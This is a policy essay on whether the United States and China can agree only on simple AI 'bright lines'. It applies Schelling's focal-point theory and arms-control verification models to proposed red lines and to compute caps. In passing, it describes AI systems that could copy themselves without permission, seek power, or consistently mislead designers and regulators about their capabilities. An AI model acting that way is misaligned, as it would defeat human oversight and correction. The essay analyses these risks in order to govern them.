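# Minimal Bright Lines as the Only Achievable Cooperation between Rival AI Powers

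## What does it mean to say that rivals can agree only on a few bright lines?

In 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI systems, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Their rule is a *bright line*, a prohibition so simple that both sides can tell what counts as crossing it. Many people who propose such rules call them "red lines". The nuclear rule sets no numerical limits, creates no inspection body and leaves both countries free to build whatever AI they like. A *minimal agreement* consists of a few rules of this sort, with no limits on quantities and little or no inspection.

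Some writers and officials hold that rival AI powers can agree on nothing more ambitious than a few bright lines. Rival AI powers are states that compete for the lead in advanced AI and distrust each other, at present mainly the United States and China. Many AI researchers worry about *loss of control*, a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. The stronger proposed remedies, such as limits on the size of new systems or international audits of the companies that build them, require more than a short list of bans. If rivals can agree only on such a list, work on getting them to adopt those remedies is wasted. But a government that wrongly believes this will settle for a weaker agreement than it could have had.

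A bright line is worded clearly enough that both sides know what it forbids, but *verification*, or checking that the other side is keeping the agreement, can still be hard. Suppose an AI system recommends a nuclear launch and an officer approves it within seconds, without review. Formally, a human has made the decision. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, The Future Society's account of a closed-door session of 76 experts in London in December 2025, records the worry that it will always be difficult to tell real human control from "rubber-stamping".

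### Uses, behaviours and development

Proposed red lines for AI differ in what they forbid, and this settles who has to obey them and when.

A ban on a *use* forbids people to use AI for a certain purpose. Examples include the nuclear rule and proposals to prohibit social scoring or weapons that kill without meaningful human control. The AI system may be capable of the forbidden task, but the duty to comply falls on whoever operates it. Governments are familiar with this kind of promise, since much of it concerns what their own armed forces and ministries do.

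A ban on a *behaviour* forbids AI systems to act in a certain way, whoever gives the order. The usual example is a ban on systems copying themselves without human permission. The developer must show before release that the system will not do this. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD.AI blog, distinguishes uses from behaviours in this way and concludes that developers of today's large language models probably cannot prove that their systems will comply. The models' internal workings are too opaque to support a confident guarantee, training them to imitate human text can itself produce unwanted conduct, and determined users keep finding prompts that defeat the safeguards.

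Some behaviours are also easier to define than others. Self-copying involves identifiable actions and outcomes, but "power-seeking", another frequent candidate, does not. For example, a system that gathers extra computing power to finish a harmless task for its user might or might not qualify. The OECD.AI post suggests that regulators mark out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then narrow the grey area between them case by case. That may work, but a limit that depends on many individual rulings is less clear than a bright line is supposed to be.

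A ban on *development* forbids anyone from building certain systems. One version would prohibit training any model with more than a set amount of compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported in November 2026 that US Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far above human ability. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" or "SI" for AI in general.) Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports that more than 60 civil society organisations and experts want a worldwide halt to work on the most capable models.

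A compute ceiling is easy to state, and operations can at least be counted. But the experts in London noted that as methods improve, developers may reach the same capability with much less compute, so a fixed ceiling would limit capability less over time. A ceiling can be a bright line in form, but because it limits a quantity, an agreement that contained one would no longer be minimal in the sense defined above. Development bans probably also require the largest concessions from rivals, because they restrict what the rivals are competing over.

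A small change in wording can turn a ban on an act into a ban on a capability. "No system may copy itself without permission" forbids the act. "No one may build a system that is able to copy itself without permission" forbids the capability, so a system could break this rule without ever having copied itself. Advocates of red lines use both forms, sometimes in the same document.

### The arguments in brief

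Proponents of minimal agreements give three reasons for them. First, a simple ban is what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an outcome that parties settle on because it stands out to all of them, even if others would serve as well. Second, such a ban needs little intrusive checking, so neither side has to open its laboratories or command posts to the other. Third, both sides fear an AI disaster because it would hurt both countries whichever of them caused it.

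US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent offered a version of this reasoning in November 2026. He described an understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi that humans must take part in any major military operation, and said the point had "nothing to do with competition" (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On this view, the two governments can agree on such a line because it is not part of their competition.

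Critics object to that same feature. Bargaining by consensus tends to produce the *lowest common denominator*, the outcome acceptable to the least willing party. Between rivals, that may well be a ban on something neither meant to do anyway. Critics also say that an easy agreement uses up *diplomatic capital* (the leaders' attention, concessions and domestic support that a government can devote to negotiations), leaving less for a stronger one.

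Some people who support red lines have milder forms of both worries. According to The Future Society, many of the experts in London warned that red lines risk becoming purely symbolic without technical means of verification. Several preferred to apply the existing treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to AI rather than negotiate new ones that might be weaker. They did not go as far as saying that minimal agreements waste effort, but they shared the suspicion that a new agreement can be worse than none.

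### Easiest, first or only

People who favour bright lines between rivals often run together three claims of very different strength.

The weakest version of the claim is that bright lines are the *easiest* agreement to reach, which leaves room for harder agreements if the parties try for them. Evidence against it would include a case in which rivals agreed on something more elaborate, such as a numerical limit or an exchange of information, with less trouble than a plain ban. Talks over a supposedly simple ban that broke down over definitions would also count. If rivals agree quickly on simple bans, but only on things neither side wanted to keep, that may explain the speed, and simplicity may have little to do with it. A fair test therefore needs simple bans on things that at least one side wanted to keep.

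Another claim is that rivals will agree on bright lines *first* and on broader measures later. According to the OECD.AI post, red lines would lay the groundwork for shared standards, incident reporting and emergency planning. This claim involves both sequence and cause. A broad agreement between rivals with no earlier narrow ban would be evidence against the sequence. The causal claim is that a limited agreement is a *stepping stone* that makes a broader one more likely. Evidence against it would include cases in which nothing followed a narrow ban for decades, or signs that the ban was a *substitute* that took the place of a broader agreement and made it less likely. A broad treaty that followed a narrow one would not be enough to establish cause, since both might have resulted from something else, such as improved relations.

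The strongest claim is that bright lines are the *only* agreement rivals can achieve. In principle, one case of two comparable rivals accepting inspection or limits on quantities, on a matter they both cared about, would refute it. But its defenders can reply that AI is harder to inspect or moves faster than anything in the historical record. They would find it much harder to dismiss an agreement of that kind on AI itself between Washington and Beijing. The absence of such an agreement doesn't establish the claim, because it fits equally well with the idea that nobody has seriously tried or that not enough time has passed. The claim should therefore specify a period, such as while Trump and Xi are in office, so that events can test it, because a claim with no time limit can be reconciled with almost any outcome.

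The "only" claim says both that rivals can achieve bright lines and that they can achieve nothing more ambitious. It would therefore also be false if rivals refused even simple prohibitions, or signed them and ignored them.

### The calls for red lines

Scientists from China and Western countries set out the best-known early list in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of conferences for AI researchers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines:

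- no AI system should be able to make copies of itself, or improve itself, unless humans expressly approve and help;
- none should act to increase its power and influence unduly;
- none should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- none should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
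- none should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

All five lines concern the behaviour or capability of systems. The last differs from the rest because it protects the tests the others depend on. Few are bright in the strict sense. "Unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave room for argument, and even the line on copying covers self-improvement, which is harder to define. Participants in London pointed out that developers already use AI systems to help train and improve other AI systems, so any limit on this would look arbitrary.

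The scientists in Beijing also proposed more than a minimal agreement. They wanted governments to immediately register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. They wanted access to world markets to depend on whether national rules meet a global standard, as determined by an international audit, and they called for multilateral institutions with enforcement powers.

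The larger campaign began on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, 2025) urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make those lines operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 people and 50 organisations signed at the launch, and the totals have since passed 300 people and 90 organisations. Signatories include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese signatories include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the AI company Z.ai. People and organisations on both sides of the rivalry have therefore signed, but neither government has.

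The organisers offer ten examples of bright lines without endorsing any of them. The examples range from the nuclear rule to a ban on systems that nobody can switch off once human control is lost. Some are one plain sentence, but the one on cyberattacks takes several technical clauses to define, which suggests that a list of "simple" prohibitions can quickly become complicated.

In their FAQ, the organisers say red lines are feasible because they are the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, a phrase critics also use. But the organisers want more than a bare ban. They call for a binding treaty, national regulators who license advanced systems, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify compliance. As a precedent they cite the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997, whose inspectorate has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles,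 more than 72,000 tonnes. Someone who thinks rivals can agree only on bright lines could reply that the Cold War was over by then. Support for red lines is still poor evidence that a person holds that view. Many of the best-known supporters think prohibitions are the easiest place to start, but worth little without verification, which a minimal agreement leaves out.

The Trump administration comes closer to the "only" claim, at least in practice. It has presented the understanding on human involvement in military operations as a major achievement, while Trump has said, according to VOA, that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But the administration's refusal to go further doesn't show that going further would fail.

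In December 2026 the Global Call's deadline is weeks away and no such agreement is in sight. The organisers had outlined a more modest target for the end of the year: a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomed red lines and invited negotiations, or a ministerial statement by willing states that launched them. The statements made that autumn were weaker than either. On 7 September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, backed red lines and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026), but he can only make recommendations. On 21 September the leaders of more than 20 countries declared that advanced AI must stay under human control and proposed to examine an international oversight mechanism. *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* (Le Monde Informatique) noted that the United States and China were not among them.

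The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, under French President Emmanuel Macron. Six countries and ten AI companies signed at first, again without the United States or China. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the text sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, which helps run the Global Call, complained that the Paris Call is too weak to be effective.

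These texts are mostly statements of principle, and it would be a stretch to call any of them an agreement on red lines. They are weak evidence about what rivals can do, because the two main rivals stayed out of the Paris Call and the September declaration, and the Global Call's proposals included enforcement as well as prohibitions. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year" (quoted in The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). That would put it almost a year past the Global Call's deadline, and he asked for a framework based on principles, with independent oversight, rather than a list of prohibitions.

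## Why would a simple prohibition be easier to agree on than a limit?

Most of the theory behind bright lines comes from Thomas Schelling, who asked how enemies manage to limit a war when they can hardly talk to each other. He addressed the question in an article, *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (Schelling, 1957), and in a chapter with the same title in his 1960 book, *The Strategy of Conflict*. Schelling (1980) is a later edition of that book.

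One of his examples is poison gas, which the armies in Europe did not use against each other in World War II. They could have settled on many other limits, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and some of these might have been fairer to one side or the other. But "some gas" leaves open how much, where and in what circumstances, and an enemy who has to guess will probably guess wrong. Each side could understand "no gas" without guessing, and could be fairly sure that the other side understood it too.

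Schelling tested this idea with simple games. In one, people had to choose a meeting place without consulting their partners, using a map that showed one house and many crossroads. Eleven people chose the house, so they all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. In another, two opposing commanders each had to draw a boundary and would clash if their lines differed. Most players drew it along the river, and the 15 who did not drew 14 different lines. The samples were informal and the players had little at stake, but the results suggest that an outcome becomes focal largely because it is the only one of its kind.

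### From guessing to negotiating

The United States and China don't have to guess, because their leaders can talk. Schelling thought that focal points also matter in open negotiations, though less.

Suppose two governments are bargaining over a limit, and each would rather concede a little than leave without an agreement. Both could accept any limit within some range, and each suspects that the other would accept slightly worse terms. Whoever proposes a limit in that range therefore invites a demand for slightly more. That demand is hard to refuse because the difference is too small to justify breaking off the talks, but the same is true of each demand that follows.

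The concessions stop where one side can explain why it is stopping. A negotiator who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can hold out there, but at 49 the other side will expect further retreat. Schelling's phrase for defending such a position is "If not here, where?" Zero is usually the easiest position to defend, because the first exception gives up the principle for refusing the second. He made the point about nuclear weapons in *Arms and Influence*, a later book excerpted at length in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). If an army may use ten of them, it is hard to explain why it may not use eleven, and if it may destroy one bridge, other targets will soon look almost as compelling.

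This is an argument for conspicuous outcomes, which can be quantities as well as prohibitions. The formula for contributions to UNRRA, the relief agency of the 1940s, ended up as a flat 1 per cent of gross national product after many complicated proposals. Several oil-royalty agreements in the Middle East converged on a fifty per cent share for each side within a few years of World War II.

Schelling also acknowledged that negotiators with enough time and lawyers could have put a line across Korea almost anywhere. And enemies in World War II kept, to a remarkable extent, to the Geneva conventions, a detailed code that experts had worked out before the war and that even covered how to mark the roof of a hospital. His theory therefore supports the claim that simple bans are the easiest agreement to reach, especially when rivals are in a hurry or barely speaking, but not the claim that they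 are the only possible one.

Schelling warned that a focal rule may discriminate against one of the parties, even if it is the only rule on which their expectations converge. A requirement that humans take part in military decisions, for example, is worst for whichever side gains most from speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces have looked to AI to decide and act faster than their adversaries.

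### A cap on training compute

Suppose Washington and Beijing negotiate a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP on any single training run, and one of them asks for 2 × 10²⁶ instead. There is no technical dividing line between the two figures, since a developer with twice the compute can probably train a somewhat better model, but not a different kind of model. A government that accepts the higher figure then has no ready answer to a request for 3 × 10²⁶. The original figure has some appeal as a power of ten, but so do 10²⁵ and 10²⁷, which differ by a factor of a hundred.

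A total ban on training compute would not solve this problem. An army can still fight without gas, but a country that gave up all training compute would have no AI, and neither government would consider that. A simple ban on development therefore has to name a category of system that both sides could do without, and an amount of compute does not define such a category.

A fixed cap would loosen as methods improve. If developers get *g* times as much out of each operation as they did the year before, then after *t* years a cap of *C* operations allows as much as *C* × *gᵗ* operations would have at the start. The table applies this formula to two illustrative rates of improvement.

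| Efficiency gain per year | What a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP allows after two years, in terms of the original methods | Cap needed after two years to be as strict as at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁶ (9 times as much) | about 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ (36 times as much) | about 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

To keep the cap as strict as it was, the two governments would have to cut it by a factor of 9 or 36 within two years. They would also have to agree on how fast methods were improving, and developers have commercial reasons to hide this. Each revision would reopen bargaining over the number, with no obvious figure to settle on. A ban on letting AI systems order a nuclear launch needs no revision, since better algorithms do not change what it forbids.

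Several governments have nevertheless arrived at similar figures. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes three cases:

- South Korea's AI Framework Act and its implementing decree pick out high-performance systems by compute, capability and effect on society, with about 10²⁶ FLOP as a reference point.
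- A framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has a separate tier for advanced systems near the same level.
- The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, aims at a comparable threshold.

This seems to reflect a preference for round numbers and precedent, much as Schelling would have expected. If the two powers ever negotiated a ceiling like the one a draft treaty on superintelligence proposes, they would be more likely to start from 10²⁶ than from 2 × 10²⁶.

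But these thresholds mostly determine which systems get extra scrutiny. A developer above the threshold faces more obligations but can continue, so a government loses little if it picks a poor number. A ceiling would require the developer to stop. Agreement on a number for scrutiny is therefore weak evidence that rivals could agree on one for a ceiling.

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank whose report GCSP discusses, proposes an international reference band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, combined with evidence that a system's capabilities go well beyond the previous state of the art. It also proposes reviewing the band as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, a system that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today will take only 10²⁶ in a little over two years. If efficiency rises sixfold every year, that will take about 15 months. The reviews would therefore have to be frequent, and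 two rivals could not settle the rule once and then leave it alone.

### Can an agreement create a threshold?

Compute can at least be measured in numbers. Many proposed red lines concern what AI systems can do, and these are harder to agree on because ability seems to grow gradually.

In an online discussion of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a critic told the organisers that a red line requires an identifiable threshold, with drastic action once someone crosses it, and that hardly any of their examples had one. Models keep improving on tests of self-replication, for instance, but no score stands out as the point at which to act. To the critic, the examples therefore looked like ordinary targets for regulation under a more dramatic name.

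Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the organisers, accepted that bans on behaviour have a troublesome grey area. But he thought the lack of a natural threshold was a reason to create one. Otherwise developers might reach superintelligence in small steps, without anyone having to decide whether to allow it. He compared AI with nuclear power and aviation, where safety rules can use a figure such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. A figure ten times higher or lower might have worked, but the industry needed to have one.

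The comparison shows that an arbitrary number can work when somebody has the authority to impose it. An aircraft manufacturer can't expect to bargain with its regulator for slightly more risk, but Washington and Beijing have no regulator above them. Limits that enemies observed without a regulator are a better test of Segerie's reply, and Schelling discusses two.

One example is the 38th parallel in Korea. It is only a line of latitude, but it was on everybody's map and became a strong candidate for the place where the armies would stop. The other example is the practice of not using nuclear weapons. A small nuclear bomb may do no more damage than a large load of ordinary explosives, so the size of the blast does not explain why governments treat the two so differently. Schelling attributed the difference to tradition. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, and every later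 year without their use strengthened the expectation that nobody would use them. In 1964 President Johnson spoke of 19 years in which no nation had used them, and Schelling commented that the 19 years were themselves part of the reason.

He also believed that governments could deliberately strengthen or weaken the tradition. In his view, routinely using nuclear explosives to move earth in construction would have weakened it, while even long discussions of a test ban would have reinforced it. This supports Segerie's view because it means people can give a line an importance that has no physical basis.

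The line against using nuclear weapons and the 38th parallel both had advantages that a threshold for AI ability would probably lack. The nuclear line depended on the kind of weapon, and Schelling doubted that the two sides in Korea could have kept to a limit on the size of nuclear weapons. The 38th parallel was a number on a scale, but it had already divided the country before the war, and its position was fixed. A score on a test of AI ability is meaningful only as long as the test is, and developers replace tests that their models have outgrown. The nuclear tradition also had time to develop, over two decades in which governments could have broken it and did not. If developers expect to pass a given level of AI ability within a year or two, a convention against passing it has little chance to form.

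Segerie proposed handling such difficulties by having a technical body define the lines in detail and update them as the science advances. That might well work, but the rivals would first have to agree on whose judgement to accept, and an agreement with a standing body that revises its terms is no longer minimal. His proposal is most convincing for thresholds that mark a difference in kind, or that at least stay fixed long enough for both sides to get used to them.

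### Words that a party can read narrowly

A rule that looks clear when two governments announce it may become less clear once one of them wants an exception. Schelling noticed that negotiators who dislike the obvious outcome can blur it by adding definitions and detail. He saw a similar effect when he asked pairs of people to divide a tax bill without speaking. When they knew only each other's incomes, most divided the bill in proportion to income. When he added facts about family size and spending habits, income no longer stood out as the obvious basis for dividing the bill, and most fell back on equal shares.

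"Major military action" can be interpreted in different ways. In describing what Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to The Straits Times. A rule covering "any" decision is all-or-nothing, but read literally it would probably rule out automatic defences that fire at an incoming missile before a person can react. A rule covering only "major" actions would allow those defences, but it raises the same questions as "some gas". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that the governments still have to decide which operations qualify. Until they do, a commander can justify handing a raid over to software by calling it minor.

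"Human control" works better, but only in its weakest sense. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi spoke of ensuring that AI "remains under human control". Control could mean that an officer examines every strike, or only that someone switched the system on last week. On the narrowest reading, the phrase forbids only operations in which no human took any part. That line is clear because zero stands out for human involvement as it does for gas, but it forbids very little. An officer who approves a machine's recommendations every day without checking them would still comply, and Liao told VOA that wartime pressure could lead commanders to do this unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

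"Self-improvement" does worst, because developers have a strong reason to want it. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, "a very plain idea". Zhipu also signed the Global Call, under the name Z.ai, but this need not contradict its plans. The line that scientists drew in Beijing in 2024 allows a system to improve itself if humans expressly approve and help, and a company could say that its managers approve the project and its engineers help to run it. American developers would have the same reason to read the line that way. That reading would allow most of what companies in either country plan to do.

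The nuclear rule of 2024 compares well with all of these because hardly anyone can dispute what counts as a nuclear weapon, though people can still argue about what it means for a human to decide.

Schelling imagined asking people to write down, separately, a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, with a prize if they all wrote the same one. He predicted that only those who chose simple, all-or-nothing limits would match many others. Chinese and American officers could test the word "major" in advance in a similar way, by each marking which of 50 listed military operations they consider major. If their answers differed widely, the word would be a poor basis for an agreement, even if both presidents firmly supported it.

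### Why anyone keeps the rule

In one of Schelling's games, a focal point helps two players coordinate even though they prefer different outcomes. They choose heads or tails without speaking, and they win money only if their choices match. Matching on heads pays $3 to player A and $2 to player B, while matching on tails reverses the two amounts. In his sample, 16 of 22 people in A's position chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 in B's, although B would have preferred tails. Once B expects A to choose heads, B's options are $2 or nothing. Either heads or tails would work as a rule if both players expected it. The focal point selects one, and then neither player has a reason to break the rule.

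Gas was different, because an army might have gained by using it if the enemy had not used it in return. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had outlawed chemical weapons in war, but in the passages that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling says that it merely provided an agreement the two sides could keep if they chose. Only the threat of retaliation with gas enforced it. He took the same view of limits in war generally. A government that breaks a limit may end up with a worse one or with none.

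Simplicity helps a little here, since it is easier to retaliate against a breach that nobody can explain away. But the other side has to notice the breach. Soldiers know when the enemy has used gas against them, while a government may never learn that its rival has trained a model above a cap or let software choose targets that an officer was supposed to choose. Retaliation also has to outweigh the gain from cheating, or neither side has a reason to keep the rule, however simple it is. A government that believes breaking a rule will give it a decisive lead in AI may expect any retaliation to come too late. Whether Washington and Beijing see their competition this way depends on what each thinks it would gain by winning and lose in a disaster.

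## How much verification does a bright line need?

To check that a rival is obeying a ban, a government often has to inspect places where the rival keeps other secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason governments so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

Coe and Vaynman give Iraq as one example. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide a weapons programme. But Saddam also lived in them, and the United States was helping Iraqis trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials concluded that it had weapons to hide. In fact, Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman think the United States and Iraq could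 have reached a deal and avoided the 2003 war if inspections had not threatened the regime's safety.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Their model has two states. One could arm in secret, while the other watches it and can respond by arming too or by attacking. The first state keeps an agreement if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain. In a simplified form, which leaves out the discount on future payoffs, the condition is:

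[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *R* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds within one period, and *d* is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *R* is the reward for keeping the agreement, which a cheater loses if caught. *G* is how much better off the cheater is after succeeding than after being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying.

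In an invented example, *p* is 20 per cent, *G* is 100, *k* is 2 and *R* is 30. The expected gain from cheating is 18 and the expected loss is 6 + 24*d*, so the watching state has to detect at least half of all attempts. If faster secret work raises *p* to 30 per cent, the watching state has to detect about 90 per cent. But if *p* stays at 20 per cent and *G* is only 40, the expected gain falls to 6, and the first state would keep the agreement even with nobody watching.

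Inspections also have to be safe for the state that admits them. Suppose the agreement is worth 20 to the watching state, whose spies would detect 10 per cent of attempts to cheat without any inspections. Suppose also that every further 10 percentage points of detection gives it military information worth 2.5 in a war or an arms race. Detection can then rise to 90 per cent before the information becomes worth more than the agreement, so any rate between the 50 per cent needed to deter cheating and 90 per cent will work. If every 10 points instead gives it information worth 10, the safe limit is 30 per cent, which is too low to deter cheating. The two states then cannot reach an agreement, and with these numbers dividing the benefits differently would not help.

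Agreements should therefore be possible where a state's own intelligence is good enough, or where inspectors would learn little except whether the other side is complying. This fits what happened between the world wars, when the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build, mostly in the open, without any inspections. They never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how badly prepared it was. In the 1980s the United States proposed to inspect Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible after American negotiators devised narrower inspections, including a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

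Coe and Vaynman chose these cases for their variety, so they show that the trade-off can block an agreement but not how often it does. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that verification becomes important only once both sides are open to a deal in principle. Vaynman has since written a book on why some rivals accept intrusive inspections and others do not. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, she argues that uncertainty about domestic politics, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

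### Hard to hide, or not worth breaking

A ban can work without inspectors if breaches are easy to see, as with battleships, or if they bring little gain, as in the example where *G* was only 40. These two kinds of ban fail in different ways, even though their texts may look the same. When breaches are visible, a state that becomes more tempted to cheat still expects its rival to notice and respond. A ban that relies on low gain can fail as soon as one government changes its mind about what cheating is worth, and the other may not find out.

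People who favour minimal agreements on AI often rely on the claim that breaking them would bring little gain. When Bessent said that human involvement in military operations had nothing to do with competition, he in effect said that neither side would gain by breaking the rule. The argument from shared fear of disaster works the same way. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a draft treaty, Scher (2025) called superintelligence self-destructive. He said that a country gains an advantage from nuclear weapons, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill the people who built it along with everyone else.

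If both governments firmly believed this, neither would need much watching. But Scher said in the same talk that people do not yet universally see AI as dangerous, and that its perceived benefits could be very high. A government that trusts its engineers to keep control may expect a large gain from something its rival considers purely disastrous. Scher's draft treaty, unlike a minimal agreement, therefore provides for an international agency with inspectors.

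The model is also difficult to apply to AI because Coe and Vaynman assume that a successful cheater reveals its new strength at once to use it as leverage. A country with a secret AI system that speeds up its research might prefer to say nothing while its lead grows. If the other side could learn of a success only through its own monitoring, the expected loss in the example would be *d* × *R*, and the detection rate needed would rise from 50 to 60 per cent. For the less valuable weapon, it would rise from zero to 20 per cent. Low gain would still reduce the need for checking but would no longer remove it.

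The model also implies that a total ban can be the hardest limit to verify, even though Schelling may well be right that zero is the easiest number to agree on. Coe and Vaynman note that a ban on all nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, at least for a country that knows how to build them. One hidden bomb matters much more if nobody is supposed to have any.

### Four AI lines compared

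The table shows what it would take to check four proposed lines. Coe and Vaynman did not write about AI, so the entries on nuclear launch extend what they say about secrets at military sites.

| Line | What someone would have to observe | Who could observe it | Access needed | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear launch | Whether software can issue a launch order alone, and whether officers really review its advice | The rival's military experts, or a neutral team that both sides trust | Command posts, launch software, exercises | How orders travel, how fast, and how an attacker could block them |
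| No uncontrolled self-copying | Whether a model copies itself in tests, and where every copy of it is running | Outside testers and data-centre inspectors | The model itself, operating logs, network traffic | Model weights, safeguards, security gaps, users' data |
| No fully automated AI development | Whether people still direct the research, and what the laboratory's AI systems are working on | Resident auditors, automated code reviewers, intelligence services | Code, experiment records, prompts and outputs, interviews with staff | Training methods, research plans, unreleased results |
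| No training above a compute cap | Where the AI chips are, and how much training they do | Inspectors, and intelligence services for undeclared sites | Chip counts, cameras, meters on power cables, sometimes code | Number, location and use of chips; code and weights if inspectors repeat part of the training |

The nuclear line is the easiest of the four to state and probably the hardest to inspect. A satellite can count missile silos, but it cannot show whether an officer has read a machine's recommendation before approving it. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of military bases, even those where Iran had reportedly tested explosives of the kind a nuclear weapon needs. Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that inspectors there could have passed targeting information to the United States. Inspectors in a nuclear command post would learn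 much more. The two governments are therefore very unlikely to verify the 2024 rule, which has to rely on neither wanting to hand the decision to software. They may well not want to, but the rule does little to reassure a government that suspects the other does.

Self-copying differs from the other three because a government could break the rule without meaning to. Hardly any state would want an AI system that copies itself out of control, but a state might want to save the time and money that strict security requires. Inspectors would therefore need to judge whether the developer is competent as well as honest.

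Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that rules about a running model are hard to check because inspectors would have to know where every copy is and confirm that each one runs with the agreed safeguards. The most promising approach they found is to keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in a few closely guarded data centres. Even then, tests cannot yet reliably show how a model will tend to behave, and a developer could tamper with the tests. Developers could train models to follow rules that both countries have agreed on, but Scher and Thiergart say that this and the other methods for guaranteeing behaviour are not "technologically mature".

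A ban on fully automated AI development concerns who does the research, and much of that research leaves little trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic improvements in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers made about half of these improvements with less computing power than eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. Scher considers clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret project would need more chips to reach the frontier and would be easier to find.

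Scher lists 28 ways to check restrictions on research. Several have precedents outside AI, such as the full-time inspectors that regulators have stationed at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. For secret projects, he puts most faith in whistleblowers and intelligence services. For declared laboratories, he puts most faith in software that reviews code and reports only possible violations.

But only people who know about a project can blow the whistle on it. Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can now advance the frontier, and an intelligence service can try to track them. Once AI systems can do the work, a secret project will need chips but few experts, so the best methods for catching a breach weaken as a laboratory gets closer to committing one. Scher thinks close surveillance of AI systems has the advantage of raising fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance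 of people. But that helps only where inspectors know about the computers, and he regards secret data centres as the hardest problem.

### What inspectors could use now

A compute cap is easier to check because large training runs need thousands of physical objects and a lot of electricity. Scher noted in his talk that one H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a sizeable town. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, and inspectors could follow new chips from there to the data centres. Some of this checking needs no access to the other country. Cold War treaties let each side monitor the other with its own satellites and other sensors, known as *national technical means*, and forbade interference with them. Satellites can spot a large data centre under construction, but they probably cannot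 show whether it will house AI chips.

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each method would take to prepare:

- Registers of chips, inspectors who count them, interviews and whistleblower programmes would take less than a year. So would limits on the data links between groups of chips, which make it inefficient to combine the groups for one large training run.
- Chips that report their own location would take two to four years.
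- A method for repeating small parts of a declared training run, on computers both sides trust, would take one to five years.
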